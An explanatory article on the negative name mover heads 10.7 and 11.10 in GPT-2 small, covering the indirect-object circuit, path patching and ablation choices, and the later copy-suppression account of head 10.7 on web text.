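# Negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small, and how to score circuit components that work against the task

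## What is the indirect-object task, and how do researchers trace a circuit through it?

A negative name mover head is a component of a language model that picks up a name from earlier in the text and lowers the model's score for that name, even when the name is the correct next word. The two best-known examples are heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head within it, both counted from zero.) In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found them while studying how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their study belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. They identified a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components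 and the connections between them, that they claim carries out the task.

GPT-2 small is an old model with only 117 million parameters that researchers study as a test case. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that it completed 92% of their indirect-object sentences correctly, against 71% for the far larger Llama-3.1 8B. It answered only 6% of simple multiple-choice questions correctly and solved almost no addition problems. They caution that such a small model may use different mechanisms from larger models trained on more data. Its indirect-object circuit has still become a standard example. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists the circuit's heads by number but credits the work to the wrong laboratory.

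### The model as a running sum

GPT-2 small takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000, and at every token it produces a prediction of the next one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the description of this computation on which Wang and colleagues draw. At each token position the model holds a vector, the residual stream. The stream begins as the sum of two vectors (embeddings), one standing for the token and one for its position. Each of the model's 12 layers then adds to it twice: first the layer's 12 attention heads add their outputs, and then its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on one position at a time) adds another. The final value is a plain sum:

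final residual stream = embeddings + outputs of all heads + outputs of all MLPs

To turn this vector into a prediction, the model rescales it with layer norm and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the rescaled vector with a token's unembedding vector is that token's logit, a raw score. A softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the total of the results, which yields probabilities.

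Because component outputs add up in the residual stream, researchers can estimate how much a head contributes to a token's logit by taking the dot product of the head's output with the token's unembedding vector. This is only an estimate because the final rescaling depends on the whole sum. The result is positive if the head writes in the token's direction and negative if it writes in the opposite direction. Elhage and colleagues already saw hints of heads and MLP neurons that clear space in the residual stream by reading information and writing out its negative.

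Only attention heads move information from one position to another, and a head's work falls into two separable parts. The QK (query-key) part settles where the head attends. The head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one; the dot products of the query with the keys, after a softmax, become attention weights that sum to 1. The OV (output-value) part settles what the head writes once it attends somewhere. It multiplies the residual stream at the attended position by a fixed matrix, W_OV, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. If Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position i to position j, and xⱼ the (layer-normed) stream at position j, then

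head output at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_OV xⱼ

Two heads can therefore have the same attention pattern and opposite effects on the logits.

### The task and its score

Wang and colleagues call their task indirect object identification, or IOI. Its sentences have four positions that matter:

When Mary (IO) and John (S1) went to the store, John (S2) gave a drink to (END)

IO is the indirect object's name and the correct answer. S is the subject's name, which occurs twice, at S1 and S2. END is the last token, where the model has to predict the next token. One simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The researchers generated their sentences from 15 templates, which they filled with names from a list of 100 English first names and with places and objects from a short list of common ones. Half of the patterns put IO first and half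 put S first, so the model cannot succeed by always choosing the name in the same position.

Their main score is the logit difference, the logit of IO minus the logit of S. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gives IO the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A logit difference is the log of the ratio between the two probabilities, so 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1 for Mary over John. But the mean probability of IO is only 49%, and about half of the model's probability falls on tokens that are neither name. An intervention can change the logits of all those other tokens without changing the logit difference.

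Two other measures take in more. Cross-entropy loss, the quantity that training reduces, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next; a probability of 49% costs 0.71. KL divergence compares two whole probability distributions P and Q over the vocabulary:

KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ P(t) · log(P(t) / Q(t))

The KL divergence between two distributions, P and Q, is 0 when they are identical and grows as they become more different. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), for example, takes the intact model's predictions as P and the predictions after an intervention as Q.

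### Ablation, path patching and the logit lens

To learn what a component does, researchers ablate it, meaning they replace its output and observe how the score changes. They can choose from several replacement values. Zero ablation sets the output to a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant. They preferred mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average output over a set of prompts. This keeps what is constant across the set, such as the fact that the head has picked up a name, but deletes what varies, such as which name it is.

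Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve the information that a name is duplicated, which is half of the solution. Wang and colleagues instead took the average over ABC prompts, which use the same templates with three unrelated random names. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives an example: "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". This sentence has no correct answer because no name repeats. Wang and colleagues also computed a separate average for each template, to avoid mixing a verb's position in one sentence with a noun's position in another.

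Counterfactual ablation, also called resample ablation or activation patching, replaces a head's output with its output on one particular other prompt. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts a single averaged activation, whereas resampling inserts many real activations in turn and averages their effects. The choice of the other prompt also determines which components the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) list the options for IOI in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If the other prompt repeats Mary instead of John, the experiment detects components that carry the value and position of IO. If it changes all the names, the experiment detects every component relevant to the task.

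The direction of patching also matters. Putting activations from a corrupted prompt into a run on the original prompt tests whether a component is necessary, while putting original activations into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the two tests can disagree. If either of two components can perform the task alone, corrupting just one of them changes nothing, so the necessity test misses both. Miller and colleagues compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that each differed from all the others in at least one respect. A circuit's faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches the full model once everything outside it is ablated, also depends on these choices.

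All these methods also make it hard to trace a route, because changing a head's output changes the input of every later head. The effect on the score therefore mixes the head's direct effect on the logits with its effect through later heads. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to separate the two. To measure how a head h influences a chosen receiver, such as the final residual stream or another head's query, they proceed as follows.

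1. Run the model on an IOI prompt and on the matching ABC prompt, and store the output of every head in both runs.
2. Run the IOI prompt again with every head frozen at its stored IOI output, except h, which gets its ABC output. The MLPs and layer norms recompute as usual.
3. Record what the receiver gets in this run.
4. Run the IOI prompt a last time with the receiver set to the recorded value, let everything after it recompute, and compare the logit difference with the original one.

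Freezing the other heads blocks any route from h to the receiver that passes through them, but routes through MLPs stay open and count as direct. When the receiver is the final residual stream, patching measures the direct effect of h on the output. The logit difference falls if h was helping and rises if h was working against the correct answer. The researchers averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later developed the technique into a general formalism.

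The logit lens shows roughly what the model is predicting at a middle layer, without intervening on the model. It applies the final layer norm and the unembedding directly to the residual stream at that layer, skipping the remaining layers, to see which tokens score highest. Readings from the earliest layers are often meaningless. McDougall and colleagues use the logit lens to find which tokens already score highly in the residual stream that head 10.7 reads.

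### The main route through the circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output towards the input words, applying path patching first to the logits and then to the inputs of whichever heads they had just found. They identified 26 of the model's 144 heads and sorted those 26 into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | The token after S1 | S1 | Copies information about S one place forward |
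| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | Signals that S occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | The token after S1 | Gives the same signal by another method |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | Steers the name movers away from S |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | Raises the logit of IO |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO | Lowers the logit of IO |
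| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | END | Names | Moves names when the main name movers are ablated |

The computation runs in the opposite order from the search. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the token just after it. An induction head ordinarily continues repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, the head raises the score of B when A appears again. It can do so because a previous token head has already marked B as the token that follows A. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 do this on repeated sequences of random tokens, which is good evidence that they are ordinary induction heads. In the IOI circuit, however, the later heads use their output as a pointer to where S first appeared, and Wang and colleagues did not establish how that works.

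The S-inhibition heads carry this information to END. They attend to S2 with an average weight of 0.51, and what they write enters the queries of the name movers, where it reduces attention to S. Wang and colleagues distinguished two signals in it, one for the position of S1 and one for the name itself, and measured each by substituting S-inhibition outputs from altered sentences. Let P be 1 when the position signal is the original one and −1 when it is reversed, and let T be 1 for the original name signal, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the reverse. The logit difference then comes out close to

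2.31P + 0.99T

with a mean error of 7% of the baseline. When both signals were reversed the logit difference fell to −3.16, so that the model preferred John nearly as strongly as it had preferred Mary. Position counts for more than twice as much as the name. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) puts the dominant part of the signal into words as an instruction not to attend to the first, or the second, name in the opening clause.

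The position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Replacing their outputs with those from sentences with an altered position signal lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as the same change to the S-inhibition heads. Using outputs from sentences with a different name in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect.

With their attention to S reduced, the name movers put an average attention weight of 0.59 on IO, and their OV matrices copy what they attend to. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers took the residual stream at a name token after the first MLP, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding, and checked whether the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for each of the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers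 had identified the name movers by path patching, because patching them lowered the logit difference. In the same run, patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it substantially.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) repeated the procedure on a deeper model and found the same main route, with inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13, which GPT-2 small does not have. Wang and colleagues also tested their own account. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. The mean logit difference dropped to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name a higher logit in 23.4% of cases. With an extra mention of John in the same place instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of such sentences without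 knowing the circuit.

The account covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running in all their circuit experiments. Ablating any single MLP after the first does little harm, but ablating all of those later MLPs together lowers the logit difference to −1.1, and the model can no longer do the task.

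## How were the negative name mover heads found, and what do they do on the task?

Wang and colleagues found the negative heads in the first experiment of their search for the circuit. They used path patching to measure the direct effect of each head at END on the logit difference. Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 caused a large drop, as the researchers expected for heads that the task depends on. Patching either of the negative heads, 10.7 or 11.10, caused a large increase.

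### Why an increase means a negative contribution

The ABC output that replaces a head's own carries no information about whether Mary or John is the answer, and over many prompts it should favour neither. If c is the amount that the head directly adds to the logit difference on the original prompt, then

patched logit difference ≈ original logit difference − c

A name mover head has a positive c, and removing the head lowers the score. Removing head 10.7 or 11.10 raises the score, so c must be negative for these heads. The relation between c and the change in score is only approximate because of the final layer norm and the remaining MLPs.

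*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* includes the same rule in its instructions to an AI agent that analyses circuits. If patching a component increases the probability of the correct token, the agent should conclude that the component was interfering with the prediction and that removing it would improve performance. The first conclusion follows from the arithmetic above, but the second depends on what one measures. Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference on one kind of sentence.

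A score can also rise after an ablation even if the ablated head wasn't working against the task. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) roughly measured how much a model learns from context by comparing its loss on the 500th token with its loss on the 50th. In small models, ablating any one of most heads other than the induction heads appeared to improve this measure. Their explanation is that a model can predict some tokens either by ordinary means or from the context, so damaging ordinary prediction leaves more tokens for the context to help with and increases its measured benefit. Path patching removes one source of such confusion because it prevents other heads from responding when the output of 10.7 changes.

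### What the heads write

A patch can increase the logit difference by raising Mary's logit or by lowering John's, so the metric does not show which name a head acts on. Wang and colleagues therefore examined each name separately. On 500 samples, they plotted a head's attention to a name against the dot product of the head's output with that name's unembedding vector. For the name movers, the correlation was above 0.81, meaning that they wrote more strongly in a name's direction when they attended to it more. For the negative heads the relationship was reversed, and they wrote in the direction opposite to the names they attended to. These dot products leave out the final layer norm, but Wang and colleagues found that approximating it was complicated and gave similar results.

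To find out whether this holds for names in general, the researchers adapted the test that had shown that name movers copy names. That test passes a name through a head's OV matrix, as if the head attended only to that name. The head's copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name lands among the five highest logits. This score can't identify a head that pushes names down, because such a head moves the name towards the bottom of the ranking. For the negative heads, the researchers therefore replaced W_OV with −W_OV. This roughly reverses the ranking, so a name in the top five is now one of the tokens that the real head lowers most. The negative heads scored 98% on this version, against 12% for an average head.

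The 12% is far above chance. With about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, a random ranking would put a given name in the top five about once in 10,000 tries. Some other heads must therefore also lower the names they attend to, at least when an experimenter forces all their attention onto one. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 differ in that they do so almost every time and have a large direct effect on the output on IOI sentences. The test covers only names and doesn't show when a head will attend to one.

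### One prompt, step by step

In the earlier example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", heads 9.6 and 9.9 attend from END to "Mary" and add a vector that raises the logit for "Mary". Heads 10.0 and 10.7 then run in parallel, since all heads in a layer read the same residual stream. Both attend to "Mary", but 10.0 raises the logit and 10.7 lowers it. Head 11.10 lowers it again in the last layer. The increases outweigh the decreases, so the model still answers "Mary".

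A hypothetical example illustrates what the subtraction changes and what it doesn't. On one prompt, the model has its average values, a logit difference of 3.56 and a 49% probability for Mary. The two negative heads together subtract 2 from Mary's logit and don't change any other token's logit.

| | With the negative heads | Without their subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3.56 | 5.56 |
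| Odds of Mary over John | 35 to 1 | 260 to 1 |
| Probability of Mary | 49% | 88% |
| Loss if the next word is "Mary" | 0.71 | 0.13 |

Mary scores higher than John in both columns, so the model picks the same name either way. The heads change how much probability it gives that name.

The negative heads lower the score of the correct name. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes them as writing in the opposite direction to the name movers and reducing confidence in the prediction. Readers may assume that the heads lower the score of the subject's name instead, as GPT-5 did in an answer that the paper reproduces. Asked to describe the circuit from memory, GPT-5 labelled head 10.7 a "subject suppressor" that attends to the subject's name and reduces its logit. The paper presents this answer as a sign that the model had memorized published findings, and does not endorse its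 content.

The patching result alone rules out GPT-5's claim that head 10.7 mainly lowers John's logit. If it did, the head would widen the gap between Mary and John, and patching it would have reduced the logit difference. Wang and colleagues found that patching increased it. GPT-5 makes a similar error about the S-inhibition heads, which it describes as writing directly against the subject's logit. In Wang and colleagues' account, they work by steering the name movers' attention. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* lists a head that does fit the label in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size. In that model's circuit for the same task, head 8.9 helps by lowering the logit of the subject's name.

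The negative heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of whichever name they attend to, whether or not it is the correct answer. On IOI sentences they attend mainly to "Mary", the correct answer, but they would lower John's logit if they attended to "John".

### The hedging guess

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, so it is odd that two heads regularly work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads might help the model "hedge" and avoid a very high cross-entropy loss when it is wrong. They called this speculation and did not test it.

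The reasoning behind it rests on how cross-entropy penalizes confidence. Imagine a model that chooses between two possible next words, gives its favourite a probability p, and is right a fraction q of the time. Its average loss is

−q · ln(p) − (1 − q) · ln(1 − p)

This is lowest when p equals q, meaning the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If the model is right 80% of the time but always gives its top prediction a probability of 99%, the average loss is 0.93, nearly all of it from the cases it gets wrong. If it lowers that probability to 80%, the loss falls to 0.50, even though its top prediction is the same. A component that always subtracts from the top prediction could therefore lower an overconfident model's loss without correcting any of its answers.

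IOI sentences cannot show whether this happens. The researchers built every sentence so that the next word is the indirect object's name, so lowering that name's probability always raises the loss, as in the last row of the table above. If the heads do hedge, the benefit has to come from other text, where an earlier name looks likely but the writer continues with something else, such as John giving the drink to his sister.

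### Signs of a role beyond names

Wang and colleagues' one piece of evidence from outside the task came from a check that their induction heads were ordinary ones. They drew sequences of 100 tokens at random from the whole vocabulary and repeated each sequence once. These sequences have no grammar and no indirect object, but in the second half, the next token is the one that followed the current token in the first half. For every head, they took the dot product of its output with the unembedding vector of the correct next token.

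Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the 20 heads that contributed most. Most of the name movers and backup name movers also wrote towards the correct token, while the negative name movers wrote against it. The researchers concluded that these heads probably take part more widely in predictions that rely on the context. The evidence is fairly thin, because they measured only the direction in which each head writes, and random tokens are unlike anything the model normally has to predict. It does show that the negative name movers can write against the correct token without names or the wording of the 15 templates.

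Olsson and colleagues had noticed something similar in other models earlier in 2022. They scored the heads of a series of language models, with up to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, on prefix matching and copying, the two properties that together define an induction head. To score prefix matching, they repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and measured how much attention a head paid to the token that had followed the current one in earlier repeats. The copying score measures whether a head raises the logit of the token it attends to, on a scale from −1 to 1. Heads that did well on prefix matching usually had positive copying scores, but in the models with more than 16 layers, a small number of these heads had negative ones.

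Olsson and colleagues called them "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and listed them among their unexplained observations. They attend like induction heads but have the opposite output, much as 10.7 attends like a name mover but has the opposite output. Olsson and colleagues' copying score is a weaker measurement than the negative copy score, because they first set every below-average logit effect to zero to concentrate on the tokens that a head raises. A negative score therefore shows that the attended token gets little of the increase, but not how far the head lowers that token's logit. They also ran no ablations on these larger models, so they had no evidence of whether the heads helped or harmed prediction. McDougall and colleagues later treated both kinds of head as one family and explained those in GPT-2 small as copy suppression.

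In 2022 nobody could tell whether that was right, because in both the IOI sentences and the repeated random tokens, the correct next token has already appeared in the context and other heads are copying it forward. A head that opposes correct answers and a head that opposes copying would behave identically on them. Telling the two apart requires text in which the copied token is wrong.

The experiments also did not establish why 10.7 attends to "Mary". Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers' attention, but they reported no similar search for the negative heads. Head 10.7 might follow the same signals as the name movers, or it might respond to the prediction of "Mary" that 9.6 and 9.9 have already written into the residual stream. Either would direct its attention to "Mary" on a normal IOI prompt. Wang and colleagues observed that the negative heads subtract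 less once the name movers are ablated, which fits a response to the prediction, but they described the reason for the change as unclear.

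## What does head 10.7 do on ordinary text?

On ordinary text, head 10.7 mostly lowers the scores of words that the model is about to repeat. McDougall and colleagues found this by running GPT-2 small on OpenWebText, an open-source recreation of its training data. Unlike the IOI sentences, web pages have many places where an earlier word looks like the obvious continuation but the writer chose another.

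### Copy suppression in three steps

McDougall and colleagues call the behaviour copy suppression and illustrate it with the saying "All's fair in love and war", cut off after "and".

1. Prior copying: components in earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the context. Here they predict that "love" will come next.
2. Attention: at "and", head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
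3. Suppression: the head writes in the direction opposite to the unembedding vector of "love", which lowers its logit.

Pushing down "love" lets the model predict "war". If researchers ablate 10.7, the model continues with "love and love", according to a post about the work by McDougall, Conmy and Rushing. The same thing happens in a passage from OpenWebText that begins "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess". The next word is "passwords", but the earlier layers favour a second "Adobe". Head 10.7 attends to the first "Adobe" and lowers the score for repeating it.

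None of the three steps involves names, grammar or the right answer. Whether the head helps therefore depends on whether the copy would have been correct. To see how this balances out, the researchers mean-ablated 10.7 along separate paths. Removing its direct effect on the logits raised the model's average loss by about 0.010, from roughly 3.03. Removing its effects through later components raised the loss by only about 0.002. The head therefore improves prediction overall, mostly by acting on the output directly. Wang and colleagues' guess about hedging required a benefit of this kind on text outside the IOI task. (McDougall and colleagues also found that the head makes the model less overconfident, though that may not be why training produced it.)

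Head 10.7 helps on average, but on individual tokens in OpenWebText, its direct effect made the prediction worse almost as often as it made it better.

### Checking the steps on web text

To test whether copy suppression is what makes the head useful, McDougall and colleagues looked at where it matters most. They ranked completions by how much the loss rose when they ablated 10.7, and sampled from the top 5%, which account for half of the head's benefit. They then checked each sampled completion against three conditions, one for each step:

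- The logit lens, applied to the residual stream that 10.7 reads, puts a token from the context among its ten most likely predictions.
- That token is one of the two in the context to which 10.7 attends most.
- It is also one of the ten tokens whose logits 10.7 lowers most.

All three conditions were met in 80% of the sampled completions. The last is hard to meet by chance, because a random ranking would put a given token among the ten most lowered only about once in 5,000 tries. The first is easier, since common words such as "the" are often both in the context and likely to come next.

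The sample is also favourable, because it comes from the 5% of completions where the head reduces the loss most. These account for only half of the head's benefit. The test shows that prediction, attention and suppression occur together, but it can't show that the prediction causes the attention. To investigate that, the researchers examined the head's weights and ran further ablations.

### What the head writes

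A head's weights are the same for any text, so McDougall and colleagues could calculate what 10.7 would do with every token in the vocabulary. They considered the simplest case, in which the head puts all its attention on one earlier token and the residual stream there holds information about that token alone. They represented the token with the output of the first MLP, written MLP₀(W_E), instead of the raw embedding W_E. Later layers seem to rely mainly on this output. When they deleted the raw embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP, the average loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

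The head's effect on the logits is then

W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E)

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and W_OV belongs to 10.7. The product is a square table with a row and a column for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens. Each column lists what the head adds to every token's logit when it attends to one particular token, leaving aside the final layer norm. The diagonal entry in that column is the head's effect on the attended token itself. A head that copies has large positive numbers on the diagonal, while a head that suppresses copies has large negative ones.

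For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column, which means that when 10.7 attends to one of these tokens, that token is among the ten it lowers most. For 98.86%, the diagonal entry was in the lowest 5% of its column. Wang and colleagues had found this reversed copying for names, and these results extend it to nearly the whole vocabulary.

On real text, the head spreads its attention, and the residual stream at each token also holds information about the words around it. The researchers therefore took every pair of positions in a sample of OpenWebText where 10.7 gave the earlier token more than 10% of its attention. In 78.24% of these pairs, the earlier token was among the ten that the head directly lowered most, so the calculation from the weights predicts the head's behavior on real text fairly well.

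The tokens that head 10.7 does not suppress are mostly function words. The least suppressed include "of", "that", "their", "the", "in" and "to". When the researchers sampled at random from the unsuppressed tokens, they again found many connecting words and few nouns. So 10.7 mainly suppresses the repetition of content words.

The head also suppresses related forms of a word. In 42% of the real-text pairs, the attended token was among the ten most lowered, but some other token fell further. In 90% of those cases, the token that fell furthest was a variant of the attended one, with different capitalization, a leading space added or removed, a singular or plural form, a different ending, or a different split into tokens. For example, one text begins "Wrap up the salmon fillets in the foil, carefully" and continues with "sealing". The earlier layers predict "wrapping", but 10.7 attends to "Wrap"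 and lowers "wrapping".

This could be a side effect of "Wrap" and "wrapping" having unembedding vectors that point in similar directions, since writing against one would then also lower the other. McDougall and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They found an average of 0.520 between the attended token and the related token that fell furthest, which they consider too low to explain the whole effect. A simple calculation supports this view. If the head wrote only against "Wrap", a related token with a similarity of 0.52 would fall further than "Wrap" itself only if its unembedding vector were nearly twice as long. They suggest that the head performs "semantic copy suppression", lowering a word together with its variants.

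### Where the head attends

The OV weights describe what happens once 10.7 attends to a token, but the second step of copy suppression also requires it to attend to the right one. McDougall and colleagues tested this with a second table:

W_U · W_QK · MLP₀(W_E)

W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. For a query-side vector q and a key-side vector k, the attention score before the softmax is qᵀ W_QK k. The researchers used the unembedding vector of a single token as q, because earlier layers predict a token by writing in that direction. They used the first MLP's output for a token in the text as k. Each row of the table shows how strongly a prediction of one token would draw the head's attention to every token in the vocabulary.

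In 95.72% of rows, the largest entry was on the diagonal. For example, if the earlier layers predict "love", head 10.7 attends more to "love" than to any of the other roughly 50,000 words that could appear in the context.

The researchers had to rule out a simpler explanation for the strong diagonal, that the head only attends to earlier copies of the current word, as duplicate token heads do. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the vector for predicting "love" is closely related to the vector for "love" as the current token. A duplicate token head might therefore produce a strong diagonal too.

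A control experiment replaced the predicted token on the query side with the representation of the current token. The median rank of the matching token fell from 1st to about 78th, which would not be expected if 10.7 simply matched identical tokens. Head 3.0, a duplicate token head in the IOI circuit, showed the opposite pattern, with a median rank of 2nd when the query side held the current token and about 1,900th when it held the predicted token. Head 10.7 therefore compares earlier words with the predicted next word, while 3.0 compares them with the current word. A rank of 78 is still very high among 50,000 tokens, so 10.7 may also weakly match identical tokens.

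The table leaves out information that the head uses on real text. McDougall and colleagues returned to the 5% of completions where 10.7 helps most and found the two tokens in each that received the most attention from the head, excluding the start-of-text marker. Their average attention weight was 0.21. When the researchers reduced the key-side input to the part that represents the token itself, the attention weight dropped by a median of 0.09. The drop was smaller, 0.06, when they let the model's later layers process the token but cut it off from the surrounding words. The head's attention to a token therefore depends partly on this later processing and partly on the token's context.

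### How much of the head's effect this explains

The two tables describe idealized inputs. To find out how much of 10.7's behaviour on real text they capture, McDougall and colleagues designed a copy-suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA), which deletes everything the head does except copy suppression. They then measured how much this changes the model's predictions.

A head's output is a sum of vectors, one from each token it can attend to, and the ablation treats these vectors as follows.

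1. Use the logit lens to see how likely each token in the context is to come next, according to the layers before 10.7.
2. Keep the vectors that come from the 5% of context tokens with the highest predicted probability. Replace all the others with their averages. This is the QK part.
3. For each vector that remains, keep only the component along the unembedding vector of the token it came from, and only if that component is negative. This is the OV part.
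4. Pass the reduced output to the final logits and compare the new predictions with the original ones.

In a passage of 100 tokens, the ablation would let five tokens influence the head's output, each only by lowering its own logit. In "All's fair in love and", it keeps only the part of the vector from "love" that lowers the logit for "love".

The researchers averaged the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions over OpenWebText to get D_CSPA. They did the same after mean-ablating the head's entire direct effect, which gave D_MA, and defined

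effect explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

The result is 100% if reducing the head leaves the predictions unchanged, and 0% if it changes them as much as removing the head would.

| Restriction on the head | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| QK part only: 5% of context tokens count | 95.2% |
| OV part only: each token can only lower its own logit | 81.1% |
| Both parts | 76.9% |

In the first row, the researchers discarded the specific contributions of 95% of the context and lost less than 5% of the head's effect, so nearly all of that effect comes from tokens that the model already considers likely. The OV restriction loses more of the effect, partly because it discards some suppression of related words. When the head attends to "Wrap", the reduced version can write only against "Wrap" itself, which lowers "wrapping" less than the real head does.

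McDougall and colleagues conclude that copy suppression makes up at least 76.9% of the head's role on the training distribution. This is a share of the head's average influence on the model's predictions, not the share of occasions on which it suppresses a copy, so completions where the head changes a lot count for more. In the 1% of completions where removing the head matters most, the ablation preserved 88.1% of its effect. The 2023 preprint and the version published in 2024 give the same figures.

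We also cannot tell from the number why the head suppresses a copy strongly in one place and weakly in another. The ablation selects which tokens may count but keeps the attention weights the head gave them, so it does not predict how much the head attends to each one. The researchers say they cannot explain exactly when, or how much, the head suppresses copies in different contexts.

A more serious difficulty is that other heads also do fairly well on this test. When McDougall and colleagues applied it to every head in the last three layers, 10.7 scored highest, but many others scored above 50%. So a high score alone doesn't identify a copy suppression head. The case for 10.7 depends on the score together with the two tables of weights and the examples from web text.

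Using KL divergence also affects the result, because it gives little weight to changes in tokens to which the model already assigns low probability. The same ablation explains 82% or 45% of the effect when scored by loss, depending on whether helpful and harmful changes are allowed to cancel out. The post by McDougall and colleagues loosely applies the 76.9% figure to both negative heads, but the paper reports it only for 10.7.

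*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) provides some support using a different method, applying sparse autoencoders to the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention layers. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set, in the hope that each direction will represent something recognizable. In layer 10, the paper reports directions associated with copy suppression, and head 10.7 contributed most to them. The two studies share two authors, so the support isn't fully independent.

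Kissane and colleagues also inspected the ten directions most closely tied to each of the model's 144 heads. They estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. If they are right, a head with one dominant role is unusual in this model, and findings about 10.7 may be a poor guide to how easily researchers could explain the others.

### Mary and John again

Copy suppression gives a simple explanation for the behaviour that puzzled Wang and colleagues. Head 10.7 suppresses "Mary" because name movers 9.6 and 9.9 have already predicted that name and the model is about to copy it. The same explanation applies to the repeated random tokens, except that induction heads make the prediction there.

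The IOI study did not establish whether 10.7 attends to "Mary" because of this prediction or because of the S-inhibition heads' signal. To separate these possibilities, McDougall and colleagues replaced only the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers, using the name movers' output on an ABC prompt instead. The S-inhibition signal was still present, so a head that used it directly should still have attended more to "Mary".

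The preference almost disappeared. After the edit, 10.7's average attention to IO exceeded its attention to S1 by just 0.08, and for 11.10 the gap was 0.0006. The researchers conclude that the name movers entirely control where the negative heads attend on this task. That seems right for 11.10, but the small remaining gap for 10.7 could reflect a minor influence from elsewhere. The result also helps explain why the negative heads subtract less when researchers ablate the name movers, because they then have less of a prediction to suppress.

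A calculation from the weights points to the same heads. The attention score depends on two residual streams, and each of these is a sum of component outputs. The head's preference for IO over S1, before the softmax, is

Δs = qᵀ W_QK (k_IO − k_S1)

where q is the residual stream at END, and k_IO and k_S1 are the streams at the two names. The researchers expanded this into separate terms, one for each pairing of a component that contributes to the query with a component that contributes to the keys. The largest terms came from 9.9 and 9.6 on the query side and the first MLP on the key side. In other words, the head compares what the name movers have written at END with the basic identity of each earlier name.

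Not all heads that lower a name's logit work this way. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) traced Pythia heads that help with the task by lowering the repeated name's logit. They found that harmful copying of that name appears earlier in training than its suppression.

### What the head responds to in a prediction

On the account so far, 10.7 attends to a word because earlier layers have predicted it. A prediction of "Mary" is a component of the residual stream along Mary's unembedding vector. But the name movers' output also contains components in other directions, and replacing the whole output, as in the IOI experiment, removes those along with the prediction.

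McDougall and colleagues therefore split the name movers' contribution to the query into a part along Mary's unembedding vector and a part perpendicular to it. For both 9.6 and 9.9, the perpendicular part mattered slightly more for the head's preference for IO over S1.

The prediction does have its own effect. In another experiment, the researchers added scaled copies of 9.9's output to the input from which the negative heads compute their queries. The more they added, the more both heads attended to "Mary", even when they added only the part along Mary's unembedding vector. So a stronger prediction is enough to increase this attention, but other parts of the name movers' output increase it too.

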